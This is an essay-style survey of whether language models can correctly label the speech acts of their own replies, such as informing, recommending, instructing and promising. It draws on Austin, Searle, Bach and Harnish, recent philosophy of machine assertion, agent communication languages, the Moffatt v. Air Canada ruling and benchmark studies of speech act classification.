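# Can language models reliably tell what kind of speech act their own output performs?

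## Speech acts and what it means for a model to label its own

A speech act is what a speaker does in saying something, such as informing, recommending, instructing or promising. Philosophers developed the theory to describe people, and they disagree about whether a language model performs such acts in the full sense, but its replies read as if it does. Suppose someone at a concert asks a model about trains home and it replies, "The last train leaves at 23:10. I'd take the 22:40. Book the seat now. I'll remind you at ten." Most readers would say that the first sentence informs, the second recommends, the third instructs and the fourth promises. The user can also ask the model which of these it has just done, and it will answer. To judge how reliable that answer is, we need a theory of what would make it right.

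### The words, the act and the effect

Speech act theory starts with J. L. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words*, lectures given in 1955 and published in 1962. Austin separated three things a speaker does. The locutionary act is saying certain words with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, and the perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying them. In Austin's example, a man says "Shoot her!" The locutionary act is saying those words, with "her" referring to a particular woman. The illocutionary act is urging, advising or ordering someone to shoot her. If he persuades the hearer to shoot her, that is the perlocutionary act.

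"I'd take the 22:40" divides the same way. A translator could put it into French without knowing what it was for. In saying it, the model recommends a train. If the user catches that train or stops worrying, those are effects of the recommendation, which the model has made even if she ignores it. Philosophers now mostly use "speech act" for the illocutionary act alone, so a model that answers "I reassured you" has guessed at the user's state of mind without naming its speech act.

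Austin distinguished illocutionary from perlocutionary acts by testing whether the speaker could spell the act out in a formula. People say "I warn you that" but never "I convince you that". The test is imperfect. In his handbook survey *Speech Acts*, Sadock points out that threatening looks like an illocutionary act, yet nobody threatens a student by saying "I threaten you with a failing grade". He also finds two readings reasonable when someone says that a bull is about to charge: the speaker may be warning the listener, or may be making an assertion that happens to cause alarm. Some disagreement over labels therefore comes from the theory itself, whether the speaker is a person or a model.

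An utterance's illocutionary force is the kind of act it performs, which Austin distinguished from its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on speech acts gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future". A hearer can understand every word of it and still wonder whether it is a prediction, a command or a threat. Austin's student John Searle wrote the distinction as F(p), where F is the force and p the content. If p is the proposition that the user takes the 22:40, then "You'll take the 22:40, I expect" predicts p, "I'd take the 22:40" recommends it, and "Are you taking the 22:40?" asks about it. To label the speech act its own reply performs, a model has to identify F, so it could summarise the reply's content perfectly and still get the label wrong.

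### Five classes, and two labels that share one

Austin sorted speech acts into five classes by going through English verbs. In 1975, Searle replaced them with five of his own, based on a dozen stated principles. He ranked three of these above the rest: the point of the act, its direction of fit, and the state of mind it expresses (Schoppa, 2025, *What the meta-illocutionary lexicon can tell us about speech act taxonomies*).

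The point of a speech act is its purpose. The point of a promise, for instance, is to take on an obligation. Direction of fit is easiest to see in a story that goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list his wife gave him while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. The two lists end up the same, but if they had differed from what was in the cart, the shopper would have had to change the cart and the detective would have had to change the list. "The last train leaves at 23:10" is like the detective's list, since the sentence is wrong if the train leaves at 23:05. "Book the seat now" is like the shopping list. Speech acts also express states of mind. An assertion expresses a belief, a directive a desire and a promise an intention. Speakers can express a state they don't have, as liars do, but the act and the state are linked closely enough that "I'll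 remind you at ten, though I don't intend to" sounds absurd.

Searle's assertives, such as informing, commit the speaker to the truth of something. Directives try to get the hearer to do something. Commissives, of which promising is the standard case, commit the speaker to doing something. Expressives, such as thanking and apologising, voice a feeling. Declarations, such as adjourning a meeting, bring about what they name. The train reply contains no expressives or declarations.

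Recommending and instructing are both directives, so Searle's main criteria do not tell them apart. They differ in the speaker's authority and in how free the hearer is to decline. Bach and Harnish define the difference precisely in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts*. Someone who instructs expresses the belief that the utterance is sufficient reason to act because of the speaker's authority over the hearer. The speaker need not care whether the hearer acts. Someone who recommends expresses the belief that there is a reason to act apart from the utterance, and intends the hearer to take that belief as a reason.

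Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, illustrates the difference between an order and advice with a parent who tells a teenager to be home by 10:30 and not to drink more than two beers. In a house with a rule about curfews but none about drink, the teenager can argue about the beers, and if he wins, the parent has to take the advice back, but the curfew still stands even if he wins an argument about it. Similarly, a user who replies "What's wrong with the 23:10?" to a model's "I'd take the 22:40" is treating the model's statement as a recommendation.

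By this standard, "instructs" is the most doubtful label in the train reply. "Book the seat now" is an imperative, but Austin noted that an imperative can be an order, a permission, a request, an entreaty, a suggestion, a recommendation or a warning. If an employer has put the model in charge of staff travel and told staff to follow it, the sentence can be an instruction. A general chatbot has no such authority over a stranger, so the same words are closer to urgent advice. Everyday usage is looser (the instructions in a recipe carry no authority), so anyone who asks a model whether it was instructing has to decide which sense they mean.

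"I'd take the 22:40" is hard to label because philosophers disagree about what kind of speech act advice is. In 1969 Searle denied that advice is a kind of request and described it as "more like telling you what is best for you", which makes it an assertive. Habgood-Coote counts the phrase "If I were you, I'd" as some of the best evidence for that view. Searle later distinguished advising someone that something is so from advising someone to do something, and by 1985, writing with Daniel Vanderveken, he classed advising as a directive. Habgood-Coote thinks both classifications are wrong, since people can advise by asserting, by directing or even by only asking questions. In his account, these all count as advising because the adviser thinks through a problem that remains the other person's to settle. Recommending is narrower than advising and fits the directive class better, because it always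 puts forward a course of action. Still, a labeller could reasonably defend classifying "I'd take the 22:40" as informing.

### When an act comes off

A felicity condition must hold for a speech act to succeed. Austin distinguished two kinds of failure. In a misfire, the act does not happen. For example, a passer-by who smashes a bottle on a ship's prow and pronounces a name has not named the ship. In an abuse, the act happens but is defective. The usual example is an insincere promise, which is still a promise.

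Searle sorted the conditions by whether they govern the content, the situation beforehand, the speaker's sincerity, or what the utterance counts as. The table uses his conditions for asserting, requesting and promising, as Sadock gives them, and Bach and Harnish's definitions.

| Act | What must hold beforehand | State of mind expressed | What the utterance counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | The speaker has evidence; the hearer does not obviously know already | Belief that the content is true | An undertaking that this is how things are |
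| Recommend | There is reason for the hearer to do the thing | Belief that doing it is in the hearer's interest | Putting that belief forward as a reason |
| Instruct | The speaker has authority; the hearer is able to do the thing | Belief that the speaker's word is reason enough | An attempt to get the hearer to act on that authority |
| Promise | The hearer would like it done; the speaker would not obviously do it anyway | Intention to do it | Taking on an obligation to do it |

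Speech acts also differ in the content they allow. A promise has to concern a future act of the speaker, and a recommendation or an instruction a future act of the hearer, while informing can take any proposition. What the hearer already knows can also affect which act is performed. If the user has just quoted the 23:10 departure, a model that repeats it confirms the time without informing her of anything. The hearer's preferences separate promises from threats. Bach and Harnish give the example "I'm going to pay you back for that", which could be either.

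Of these conditions, sincerity does not affect whether a label is correct, but ability might. An insincere promise is still a promise, so a model could correctly label "I'll remind you at ten" as one without knowing whether it intends to follow through. On ability, the Stanford Encyclopedia entry first says that a speaker can promise only what is in the future and under the speaker's control, then offers a weaker version, that nobody can promise what both sides obviously know to be impossible. If a model has no means of sending a message at ten and the user doesn't know that, then under the strict version the model has only tried to promise, while under the weaker one it has made a promise that it will break.

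### One sentence, several acts

In an indirect speech act, the speaker performs one act using a sentence whose form suggests another. The stock example is "Can you pass the salt?", which has the form of a question about the hearer's abilities. Sadock sets out how the hearer gets from the question to the request. The hearer can obviously pass the salt, so if the speaker is being cooperative, she must want more than an answer. Being able to pass the salt is a precondition of passing it, they are at dinner, and she can't reach it, so she is asking the hearer to pass it. The question works as a request because it concerns one of the felicity conditions of a request. Stating another of these conditions, the speaker's desire, also works. Searle's example, in the chapter on indirect acts in *Expression and Meaning* (1979), is "I want you to do it", which is incidentally a statement and primarily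 a request.

A sentence can genuinely perform two speech acts at once. Sadock reports Searle's case of a wife who remarks at a party, "It's really quite late", which both states a fact and suggests going home. Similarly, "The last train leaves at 23:10" both informs and warns a user who has just said she means to stay until 23:15. The four sentences of the reply might also together amount to one piece of advice about getting home. Asking for a single label then forces the model to omit a correct one, and two labellers can disagree simply because one labelled the sentences and the other labelled the whole reply.

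There are limits to how much a hearer may read into a sentence. Someone who asks a smoker whether he intends to quit probably hopes he will, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the question is a suggestion only if the speaker means the smoker to take it as one and makes that intention discernible. The philosopher Rod Bertolet goes further and argues that supposed indirect acts are only signs of what the speaker wants or hopes. If Bertolet is right, the sentence about the last train only informs the user, even if the user finds it alarming.

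### Labels before, during and after

A self-label is a model's statement of which speech act its output performs. The model can give it at three points, and the timing changes what kind of statement it is.

A model can label a speech act before performing it, by opening with "Here's some general information" or putting the heading "Warning" over a paragraph. Austin counted titles such as "Manifesto" among the devices that show how a text should be taken. But a label written first is also a prediction about the text that follows, and it may be wrong. A model could write "Here's some general information" and follow it with an instruction such as "Book the seat now".

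A model can label its own speech act within the output, by writing "this is only a suggestion" or "I promise I'll remind you". Austin insisted that making the force explicit in this way is different from describing it. A man who bows deeply might be paying his respects or looking at the flowers. Raising his hat as well makes clear that he is paying his respects, but it doesn't report that he is. Likewise, Austin held that "I promise" helps to make the utterance a promise and is neither true nor false, so it cannot be inaccurate in the way a report can. Bach and Harnish instead treat such formulas as assertions through which the speaker indirectly performs the further act, which would make them true or false. The label also doesn't always determine how the utterance is taken. Austin noticed that the speaker's position matters too, as when someone says "coming from him, I took it as an order",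 and a manager's "only a suggestion" can be hard to decline.

A label given afterwards is a report. Austin has an example close to the train reply: one person says "I shall be there" and another asks, "Is that a promise?" The speaker may answer yes, or may say that it was only an intention, or only a forecast by someone who knows his own weaknesses. Schoppa cites Schneider's classification of how speakers use words like "promise" and "suggestion": to perform an act, to report one, to query someone else's, or, as in Austin's example, to comment on an earlier act of their own and explain its force.

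After-the-fact answers can change the speech act they are meant to describe. "Yes, I promise" creates a promise even if there was none before, and a speaker can also withdraw a claim, or a promise if the other party allows it. If a model writes "Book the seat now" and later adds "That was just a suggestion, by the way", it may be reporting the force of the first sentence or softening it. An evaluator therefore has to check the label against the reply as it stood when the user first read it.

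Whether a model has labelled its own speech act correctly can depend on the words, the speaker, the hearer and the setting. Adding "without fail" to "I'll remind you" makes it more like a promise, and adding "probably" makes it more like a forecast. The words alone are not enough, since someone who says "I hereby promise" in their sleep has not promised anything. The correct label may also depend on the speaker's beliefs, desires or intentions, and on the speaker's powers, such as authority over the user or a working way to send a reminder. It may depend too on what the user already knew and on uptake, which is the user's recognition of which act the speaker was performing. Some acts need more than recognition from the hearer, such as a bet, which the other side must accept. Most of the evidence about language models tests these factors separately, often in experiments designed to answer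 other questions.

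## What would make a self-label correct

Suppose the user asks the model what it was doing when it wrote "I'd take the 22:40", and the model answers that it was making a recommendation. Whether that answer is correct depends on the criterion used to classify the speech act. The four main candidates are what the speaker intended, what such words conventionally do in that setting, what the hearer took them to do, and what the speaker became answerable for by saying them. When two people talk, these criteria usually give the same result, so the choice between them hardly matters. They give different results more often with a language model, mainly because nobody is sure whether it has intentions.

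### Four standards for one sentence

Under the intention standard, the speaker's intentions determine which speech act was performed. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, summarise Paul Grice's influential version. Someone who asserts something intends the hearer to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. Recommending fits the same pattern: the speaker wants the user to treat the speaker's preference for the 22:40 as a reason to catch it, and wants her to see this. A friend who says "I'd take the 22:40" because she likes half-empty trains, and who doesn't care what anyone else does, has only said something about herself. If a model has no intentions at all, its label "I was recommending" is either false, because it reports an intention that never existed, or empty, like a remark about the king of France's hair when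 France has no king.

By the standard of conventional form in context, the sentence is a recommendation, because English speakers commonly use "I'd take" to recommend something and the user has just asked how to get home. This is so even though the sentence literally describes what the speaker would do in an imagined situation, and models don't take trains. It is also so regardless of what happened inside the model or how the user interpreted the sentence. If the user had instead asked for a scene in a short story, the same words would be dialogue in which a character recommends a train, and the model would not have recommended anything.

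Under the uptake standard, the speech act an output performs depends on how the hearer takes it. A confident traveller reads a sentence as a suggestion, while an anxious one who treats the chatbot as an authority may read it as an instruction, in which case it is an instruction for her. Austin gives this standard some support, since he thought that a speaker has not warned an audience that didn't hear or understand him. One awkward result is that if a model sent the same sentence to a thousand users, its label would be right for some and wrong for others. Theorists also tend to explain uptake as recognising what the speaker intended, so for a model without intentions it has to mean something weaker, such as the hearer attributing an act to the model.

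The commitment standard concerns what the speaker has to answer for afterwards. *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* defends the view that asserting something commits the speaker to its truth, and treats that commitment as an obligation. According to Williams and Bayne, people expect an asserter to defend the claim against reasonable challenges, explain it, not contradict it a moment later, and take it back if the support for it fails. After "I'd take the 22:40", the user can fairly ask what is wrong with the 23:10, but she can't complain that the speaker failed to board the train, as she could after a promise to travel with her. If no 22:40 runs that night, she can complain about that, because the sentence also committed the speaker to there being such a train. By this standard, "I was recommending" is correct and "I was informing you" is partly correct.

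The table compares the verdicts in the ordinary case and in two harder ones.

| Standard | Ordinary case | The user takes it as an order | The model has no intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's intention | Recommends | Recommends | No act, so the label is false or empty |
| Conventional form in context | Recommends | Recommends | Recommends |
| Hearer's uptake | Recommends | Instructs | Whatever the user takes it to do |
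| Public commitment | Recommends | Recommends | Recommends, if someone answers for it |

### Whether models perform speech acts at all

Williams and Bayne cite several philosophers who think the last column is correct. One of them, Reto Gubelmann, argued in 2024 that speaking is a form of action, that action requires intentions, and that language models have none. His test is whether it makes sense to distinguish a malfunction from a deliberate wrong. A police officer can misread a number plate or write down the wrong number on purpose. If a model gives hopeless advice about hunting deer, Gubelmann thinks it has malfunctioned and that it would be silly to ask whether it was trying to protect the deer.

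Williams and Bayne reply that beliefs and intentions come in degrees and that models may have some of their ingredients. They cite an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found directions in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Todd and colleagues found internal states that represent a task, such as translating English into Spanish, and could start or interrupt the task by altering them. These findings make Gubelmann's test somewhat easier to apply. If a model outputs a departure time that it internally represents as false, that differs from an ordinary mistake. Gubelmann could still say that the goal behind the output came from training or the prompt and so was never the model's own, and it is hard to see what experiment would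 settle that.

Gubelmann's view can still allow some self-labels to be correct. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) reports that Gubelmann holds elsewhere that words get their meaning from a community's norms of use, and that those norms leave traces in training data that a model can learn. Someone could therefore deny that the model recommended anything but accept that it used the kind of words people use to make recommendations.

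Rosen and Dale (2024), in *LLMs Don't "Do Things with Words"*, also hold that models lack illocutionary intent, but they use this as an assumption to measure something about people. They collected 4,045 replies to about 179 comments on Reddit forums about Star Wars, Star Trek and dogs, and had GPT-3.5 write 537 replies in the style of a forum member. They estimated how much of the original comment's meaning a reader could recover from each reply, using an entropy score that is lower when the reply stays closer to the comment. After adjusting for factors including the forum, the comment's length and its author, they found that the model's replies scored 2.71 bits lower than the human ones.

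Rosen and Dale interpret the gap as the contribution of human illocutionary intent. This interpretation assumes that the model had no such intent, so the gap can't also be evidence that it had none. They discuss two other explanations suggested by a reviewer, that training may push models towards predictable text and that people on Reddit may reply only when they have something to add. The prompt could also matter. They prompted the model to sound like a forum member but gave it no goal, and a person given the same instructions might also stick close to the comment.

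*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches the sceptical conclusion differently. It argues that speech acts require a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, and that this ability requires an understanding of causes, which models cannot learn. The claim about causes looks weak, because coding agents now routinely change a line of a program, run it again and use the result to find what caused a fault. That is at least a working grasp of causes in one domain. The claim that speech acts require a theory of mind is also open to doubt. Williams and Bayne point out that even adults often talk without the elaborate reasoning about other minds that Grice's account seems to require.

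Defenders of machine speech can concede that a model has no beliefs or intentions and call what it does "quasi-assertion", but Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, rejects this defence. The defence is that the missing mental states perhaps make no difference, since passengers learn of a gate change from an airport loudspeaker in the same way whether an employee or a computer made the announcement. Almotahari argues that people typically pass on knowledge by cooperating, and that cooperation takes "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. In a joint activity, whoever receives such respect owes it in return. A user who closes the tab while a chatbot is still writing owes it no explanation or apology, though they would owe one to a friend they walked away from mid-sentence.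 Almotahari concludes that the chatbot never had any such respect for the user and so cannot assert, even in the quasi sense.

The argument only works if respect always creates a debt, and Almotahari accepts that it doesn't between an adult and a small child, because the adult carries the conversation. One could object that a chatbot relates to its user as the adult does to the child. Almotahari would probably reply that talk with small children isn't fully cooperative conversation, in which case talk with chatbots wouldn't be either. The conclusion is also narrow, because Almotahari uses "assertion" for one particular way of passing on knowledge and doesn't dispute the everyday sense, which covers declarative speech in general. A model's label "I was informing you" could therefore be correct in the everyday sense even if Almotahari's argument succeeds.

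### Who answers for the words

Other objections target the commitment standard, which seemed not to require intentions. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that something can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing and those who deal with it can sanction it. They think some fine-tuned models meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because losing credibility is a sanction only if it is bad for the one who loses it, and they see little reason to think it is bad for a chatbot. They compare a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a complaint button. The thermometer responds to criticism, but nobody has punished it. If they are right, a model may be unable to take on a commitment at all.

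The commitment might then belong to someone else. The philosopher Philip Nickel compared a machine that produces speech to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She does the talking, but the request is his. On this view, a railway chatbot that says "I recommended the 22:40" is right that a recommendation was made but wrong about who made it. The idea suits a railway's own chatbot better than a general one because, as Williams and Bayne point out, it isn't clear whom a general chatbot would be speaking for. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves nobody properly responsible for what they say. Löhr sees two remaining options, which are to deny that chatbots speak or to widen the notion of responsibility to cover them.

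Williams and Bayne take a position between the two camps. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day may only half understand the word and has little grasp of other minds, so it isn't clear that she has asserted anything, though she is on her way to doing so. They call this proto-assertion and think that chatbots do something comparable, with a different mix of strengths. Green and Michel had already objected to the idea of partial speech acts because a speaker either does or doesn't promise or assert something. Williams and Bayne reply that most capacities, such as walking, have no sharp boundary.

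Their toddler example also applies to self-labels. The toddler says "zoo!" to report where she went and "book!" to get someone to read to her. An adult who mixes these up has made a mistake, whether or not either word amounts to a full speech act. Similarly, "I was recommending" can be the right label for the model's sentence and "I was promising" the wrong one, however the dispute about full speech acts is resolved. Even the philosopher Fintan Mallory, who treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe, could agree that the first label is true within the make-believe and the second false.

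Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, ask which speech acts suit a conversational system, leaving open whether machines have minds. They give each of Searle's classes its own test. An assertive such as "It's raining" should be true. A directive should point to an effective way of reaching an end that the listener has reason to pursue. A speaker should honour a commissive, such as a promise. They are wary of expressives such as "I'm so angry right now", because these presuppose feelings, and of declarations, because a chatbot rarely has the authority to make them effective. They also worry about commissives, because a system with little or no memory of what it said would struggle to keep a promise.

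These tests judge how well an act went, not which act it was, since a broken promise is still a promise. But they show why a user might care about the label. If the model says it was only informing her about the 22:40 train, she only needs to check the timetable. If it says it was recommending the train, she should also ask whether the train suits her, since a train can run on time and still be the wrong one for her.

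### Programs that had to label their messages

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem when they designed languages for programs to exchange messages. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) required the sending program to label every message. The label "tell" marked a message meant to change the receiver's beliefs, and "achieve" marked one meant to change its goals. FIPA-ACL, a standard released in 2002 and closely based on KQML, had labels such as "inform" and "request". *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) explains that the designers based these languages on speech act theory and made the force of each message explicit so that programs could process it more easily.

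Somebody then had to define the labels. In 1994 Labrou and Finin did this for KQML by listing what must be true of both programs before and after each kind of message. For a sender S to tell a receiver R that X, the condition on the sender is:

bel(S, X) ∧ know(S, want(R, know(R, bel(S, X))))

The label "tell" requires that the sender believe X and know that the receiver wants to know whether the sender believes it. After the message is sent, the receiver knows that the sender believes X, and the sender knows that the receiver knows this. So a timetable program that labels the message "The last train leaves at 23:10" as "tell" uses the label correctly only if it believes that the last train leaves at 23:10.

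Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that outsiders cannot verify such meanings, and Michael Wooldridge raised the same problem that year. Vieira and colleagues illustrate it with old software in a wrapper that lets it send KQML messages. The software has code and data, but there is no agreed fact about what it believes. It could label every message "tell", and no inspector could show that it was breaking the rules. Vieira and colleagues solve the problem for AgentSpeak, a programming language in which each program keeps an explicit store of beliefs that an inspector can read. They concede that, formally, their solution covers only AgentSpeak programs. Language models keep no such store, and researchers still disagree about whether the truth-tracking directions inside them count as beliefs.

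Singh instead proposed defining messages by social commitments, which one party owes to another and outsiders can track. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of AI agents that promise what they cannot deliver, credits Singh's papers of 1999 and 2000, among others, with treating commitment as a relation between agents. Under Singh's approach, a program that informs another is answerable for the truth of its message, whatever it believes. If the last train turns out to leave at 23:05, an inspector can tell who was at fault from the message log and the real timetable alone.

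Anyone who scores a chatbot's self-labels also faces Singh's choice. But a label that a chatbot gives afterwards only describes what kind of message it sent, whereas a KQML label was part of the message and helped determine its kind.

### A tribunal decides what a chatbot's statement was

Institutions have also begun to make such decisions, usually because someone has lost money. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of his ticket's issue date, even if he had already travelled. It linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

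The chatbot's words could be called an instruction, since they told Moffatt how to apply, and a customer might also take them as a promise of money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated them as a representation of the airline's policy, which makes them information in the terms used here, and found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal considered whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, but not what the chatbot intended. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

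A German court has since ruled similarly. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a case in which a medical practice's chatbot allegedly told consumers, falsely, that its two doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. Both decisions are early, neither comes from a high-level court, and the German case is still under appeal. But both bodies decided what a chatbot's words counted as, and who was responsible for them, without taking a view on whether a chatbot can mean something.

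### The competent reader

An evaluator needs a standard that doesn't depend on settling the philosophical debate, and that a second evaluator could apply to the same conversation with much the same result. Intention meets neither requirement, and uptake makes the label depend on who is reading. Conventional form in context works better. The Canadian tribunal's question about reasonable reliance suggests a way to account for the hearer as well, by considering a reasonable reader instead of the actual one.

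From here on, a self-label is correct if it names what a competent reader who knows the setting would take the output to do. The setting includes the conversation so far, the role the operator has given the model, and what the user evidently already knows. By this standard, "I'd take the 22:40" is a recommendation, even if an anxious user reads it as an order and even if the model intended nothing by it. Some researchers already measure model behaviour in a similar way. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, sort harmful outputs by the illocutionary act each performs, which they treat as part of the system's behaviour, separate from its effects on the world.

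Competent readers sometimes disagree, and then more than one label is correct. They can also agree and still miss something important. Suppose a company has trained a model to fill its emptier trains, and the model writes a paragraph about departures that every reader takes for neutral information. "I was informing you" is then the correct label, although it omits the company's aim, which the user would most want to know. Such a case needs to be flagged alongside its score. The same applies to a promise the system has no means of keeping, and to any experiment that scores labels against something other than readers' judgment, such as what the writer claims to have meant.

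## How well models and people read speech acts from text

If the correct label for a speech act is the one a competent reader would give, a model can often label its own output just by reading it. A model that wrote "I'd take the 22:40" can reread the conversation and recognize a recommendation, as any other reader could. Its label therefore shows special knowledge only where it is more accurate than an outside reader's label for the same text. Researchers have measured how accurately people and models label text they didn't write, but mostly in conversations between people and seldom in chatbot output.

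### Accuracy, F1 and kappa

Accuracy is the share of labels that match a set of reference labels, usually ones people assigned. It can mislead when one speech act is much more common than the others. Suppose a model writes 100 replies, and competent readers take 90 of them as informing and 10 as recommending. A labeller that calls every reply "informing" is 90% accurate but finds none of the recommendations.

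Macro-averaged F1, or macro-F1, gives rare acts the same weight as common ones. For each act, precision (P) is the share of the labeller's uses of that label that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of real cases that the labeller finds. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each act. The labeller that always answers "informing" has an F1 of 0.95 for informing and 0 for recommending, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

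Cohen's κ measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if they worked independently and used each label as often as they actually do. For the labeller that always answers "informing", p_o is 0.90 and p_e is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90, so κ is 0.

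A second labeller might find 5 of the 10 recommendations but also label 3 of the informing replies as recommendations, which makes it right about 92 replies. It labels 92 replies "informing" and 8 "recommending", so p_e is 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.836, and κ is (0.92 − 0.836)/(1 − 0.836), or about 0.51.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything "informing" | 90% | 0.47 | 0 |
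| Finds 5 of 10 recommendations and adds 3 false ones | 92% | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The labellers' accuracy differs by only two points, although the first cannot tell the acts apart at all. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, a κ of 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect. These names are conventions, and the "moderate" labeller in the example missed half of the recommendations.

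κ also measures agreement and not correctness, so two labellers who make the same mistakes get a perfect score. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) had three models label what people wrote to an AI assistant, for instance while playing Connect Four. The three models agreed with one another on every turn. Against a researcher's labels for 60 of the messages, however, their joint verdict reached a κ of 0.93 for requests for a solution and only 0.56 for questions that reveal a gap in the user's knowledge. Asking several models for a label and finding that they agree is therefore weak evidence that the label is right.

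### Conversations between people

SPICE-Ireland is a collection of transcribed Irish English speech that linguists have annotated with Searle's classes. *Empirical Evaluation of Automatic Speech Act Classification* used it to compare simple statistical classifiers with language models, including OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. GPT-4o did best after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples). It reached 87% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 67%, so it must have done much worse on some of the rarer acts. Fine-tuning closed 46% of the gap between the simplest classifier and a perfect score, which puts that classifier at about 76% accuracy, so much of the task is evidently easy. The 87% may be a little too low, because experts who looked at the disputed cases often sided with the model.

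*Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (Vasselli, Kardinata and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for DailyDialog, a set of everyday English dialogues with four labels. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.94 for questions and 0.92 for informing, which made up 88% of the turns. Its F1 was only 0.63 for directives and 0.64 for commissives. These two classes cover three of the four acts in the train reply (recommending, instructing and promising).

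Vasselli and colleagues got better results with their own 15-label scheme. Two native speakers labelled 105 turns and agreed with a κ of 0.84. GPT-4o, working from the same definitions and examples, reached 0.82 with one of them and 0.77 with the other, so it agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other. But the researchers had already dropped labels on which annotators disagreed in a pilot, such as "explain", which was hard to tell from "inform" and "clarify". The result therefore shows that a model can apply clear labels but gives little evidence about how well it applies unclear ones.

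Agreement between models and people also depends on the number of labels. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) tried to predict when online discussions turn hostile. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, label sentences with 50 speech act verbs or "other". Their prompt asked for the act that listeners would perceive, which is close to the competent reader's standard. For example, "Yeah, you're right" followed by an absurd concession in a heated thread should count as disagreeing and criticising. On 85 sentences that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, agreement between the model and the researcher was κ = 0.53. Merging the labels into five broad classes raised it to 0.88.

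The score rose because, once the labels were merged, confusing two kinds of directive no longer counted as an error. The model had not read the sentences any better. A labeller that chose at random between "recommending" and "instructing" could still get a perfect score on the five classes, so the 0.88 does not measure whether a model can separate those two.

Giving models definitions of the speech acts also makes a large difference. Todorović, Flogie and Hari (2025), in *Generative AI in Pragmatics*, had chatbots label 762 utterances in Harold Pinter's play *The Birthday Party* using a scheme of 25 acts. With a 20-page description of the scheme and an annotated excerpt, OpenAI's o1 matched the experts' labels on 82% of utterances, DeepSeek-R1 on 79% and Gemini 2.0 Pro on 75%. When DeepSeek-R1 had the excerpt but had to look up the scheme online, it matched 29%. Under the same condition,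 GPT-4o matched 26% and gave 537 utterances labels that weren't in the scheme. Giving the models 80 pages instead of 20 made them slightly less accurate.

A user who asks a chatbot "What were you doing when you said that?" supplies no definitions, so the chatbot may answer with a word that is reasonable in everyday English but wrong under the evaluator's scheme. Evaluators who score a chatbot's labels for its own speech acts should either define the labels in the question or accept any answer that is correct in some ordinary sense.

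### When the form points the wrong way

Indirect speech acts are a harder test because the labeller can't rely on the form of the sentence. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, wrote 240 short scenes in which the same sentence appears in two settings. When a wife asks her husband about the weather and he says "It's nice outside", he is informing her. When she says it to him after he has spent the whole day on the sofa, she is suggesting that they go out. Given four options, 52 Korean adults chose the expected speech act 77.6% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus, the best of 12 models from 2023 and 2024, did so 71.9% of the time.

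Statements that served as directives were the hardest to interpret. People got 72% of these right and Claude 3 Opus got 63%, while every other model scored below 40%. Most models tended to choose the literal reading. The models other than Claude 3 Opus scored, on average, about 32 points lower on indirect sentences than on direct ones.

One item shows a problem with the scoring. A member of staff tells people queuing outside a restaurant, "It's sold out." According to the answer key, this suggests that they go somewhere else, but all 52 people and all 12 models classified it as providing information. By the competent reader's standard, the key counted a correct answer as an error. When another speaker pointed at an air conditioner and said "It's too cold", 51 of the 52 people and 10 of the 12 models recognised a request. Some of the apparent errors that people and models make in such tests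 may therefore come from items whose intended hint readers don't recognise.

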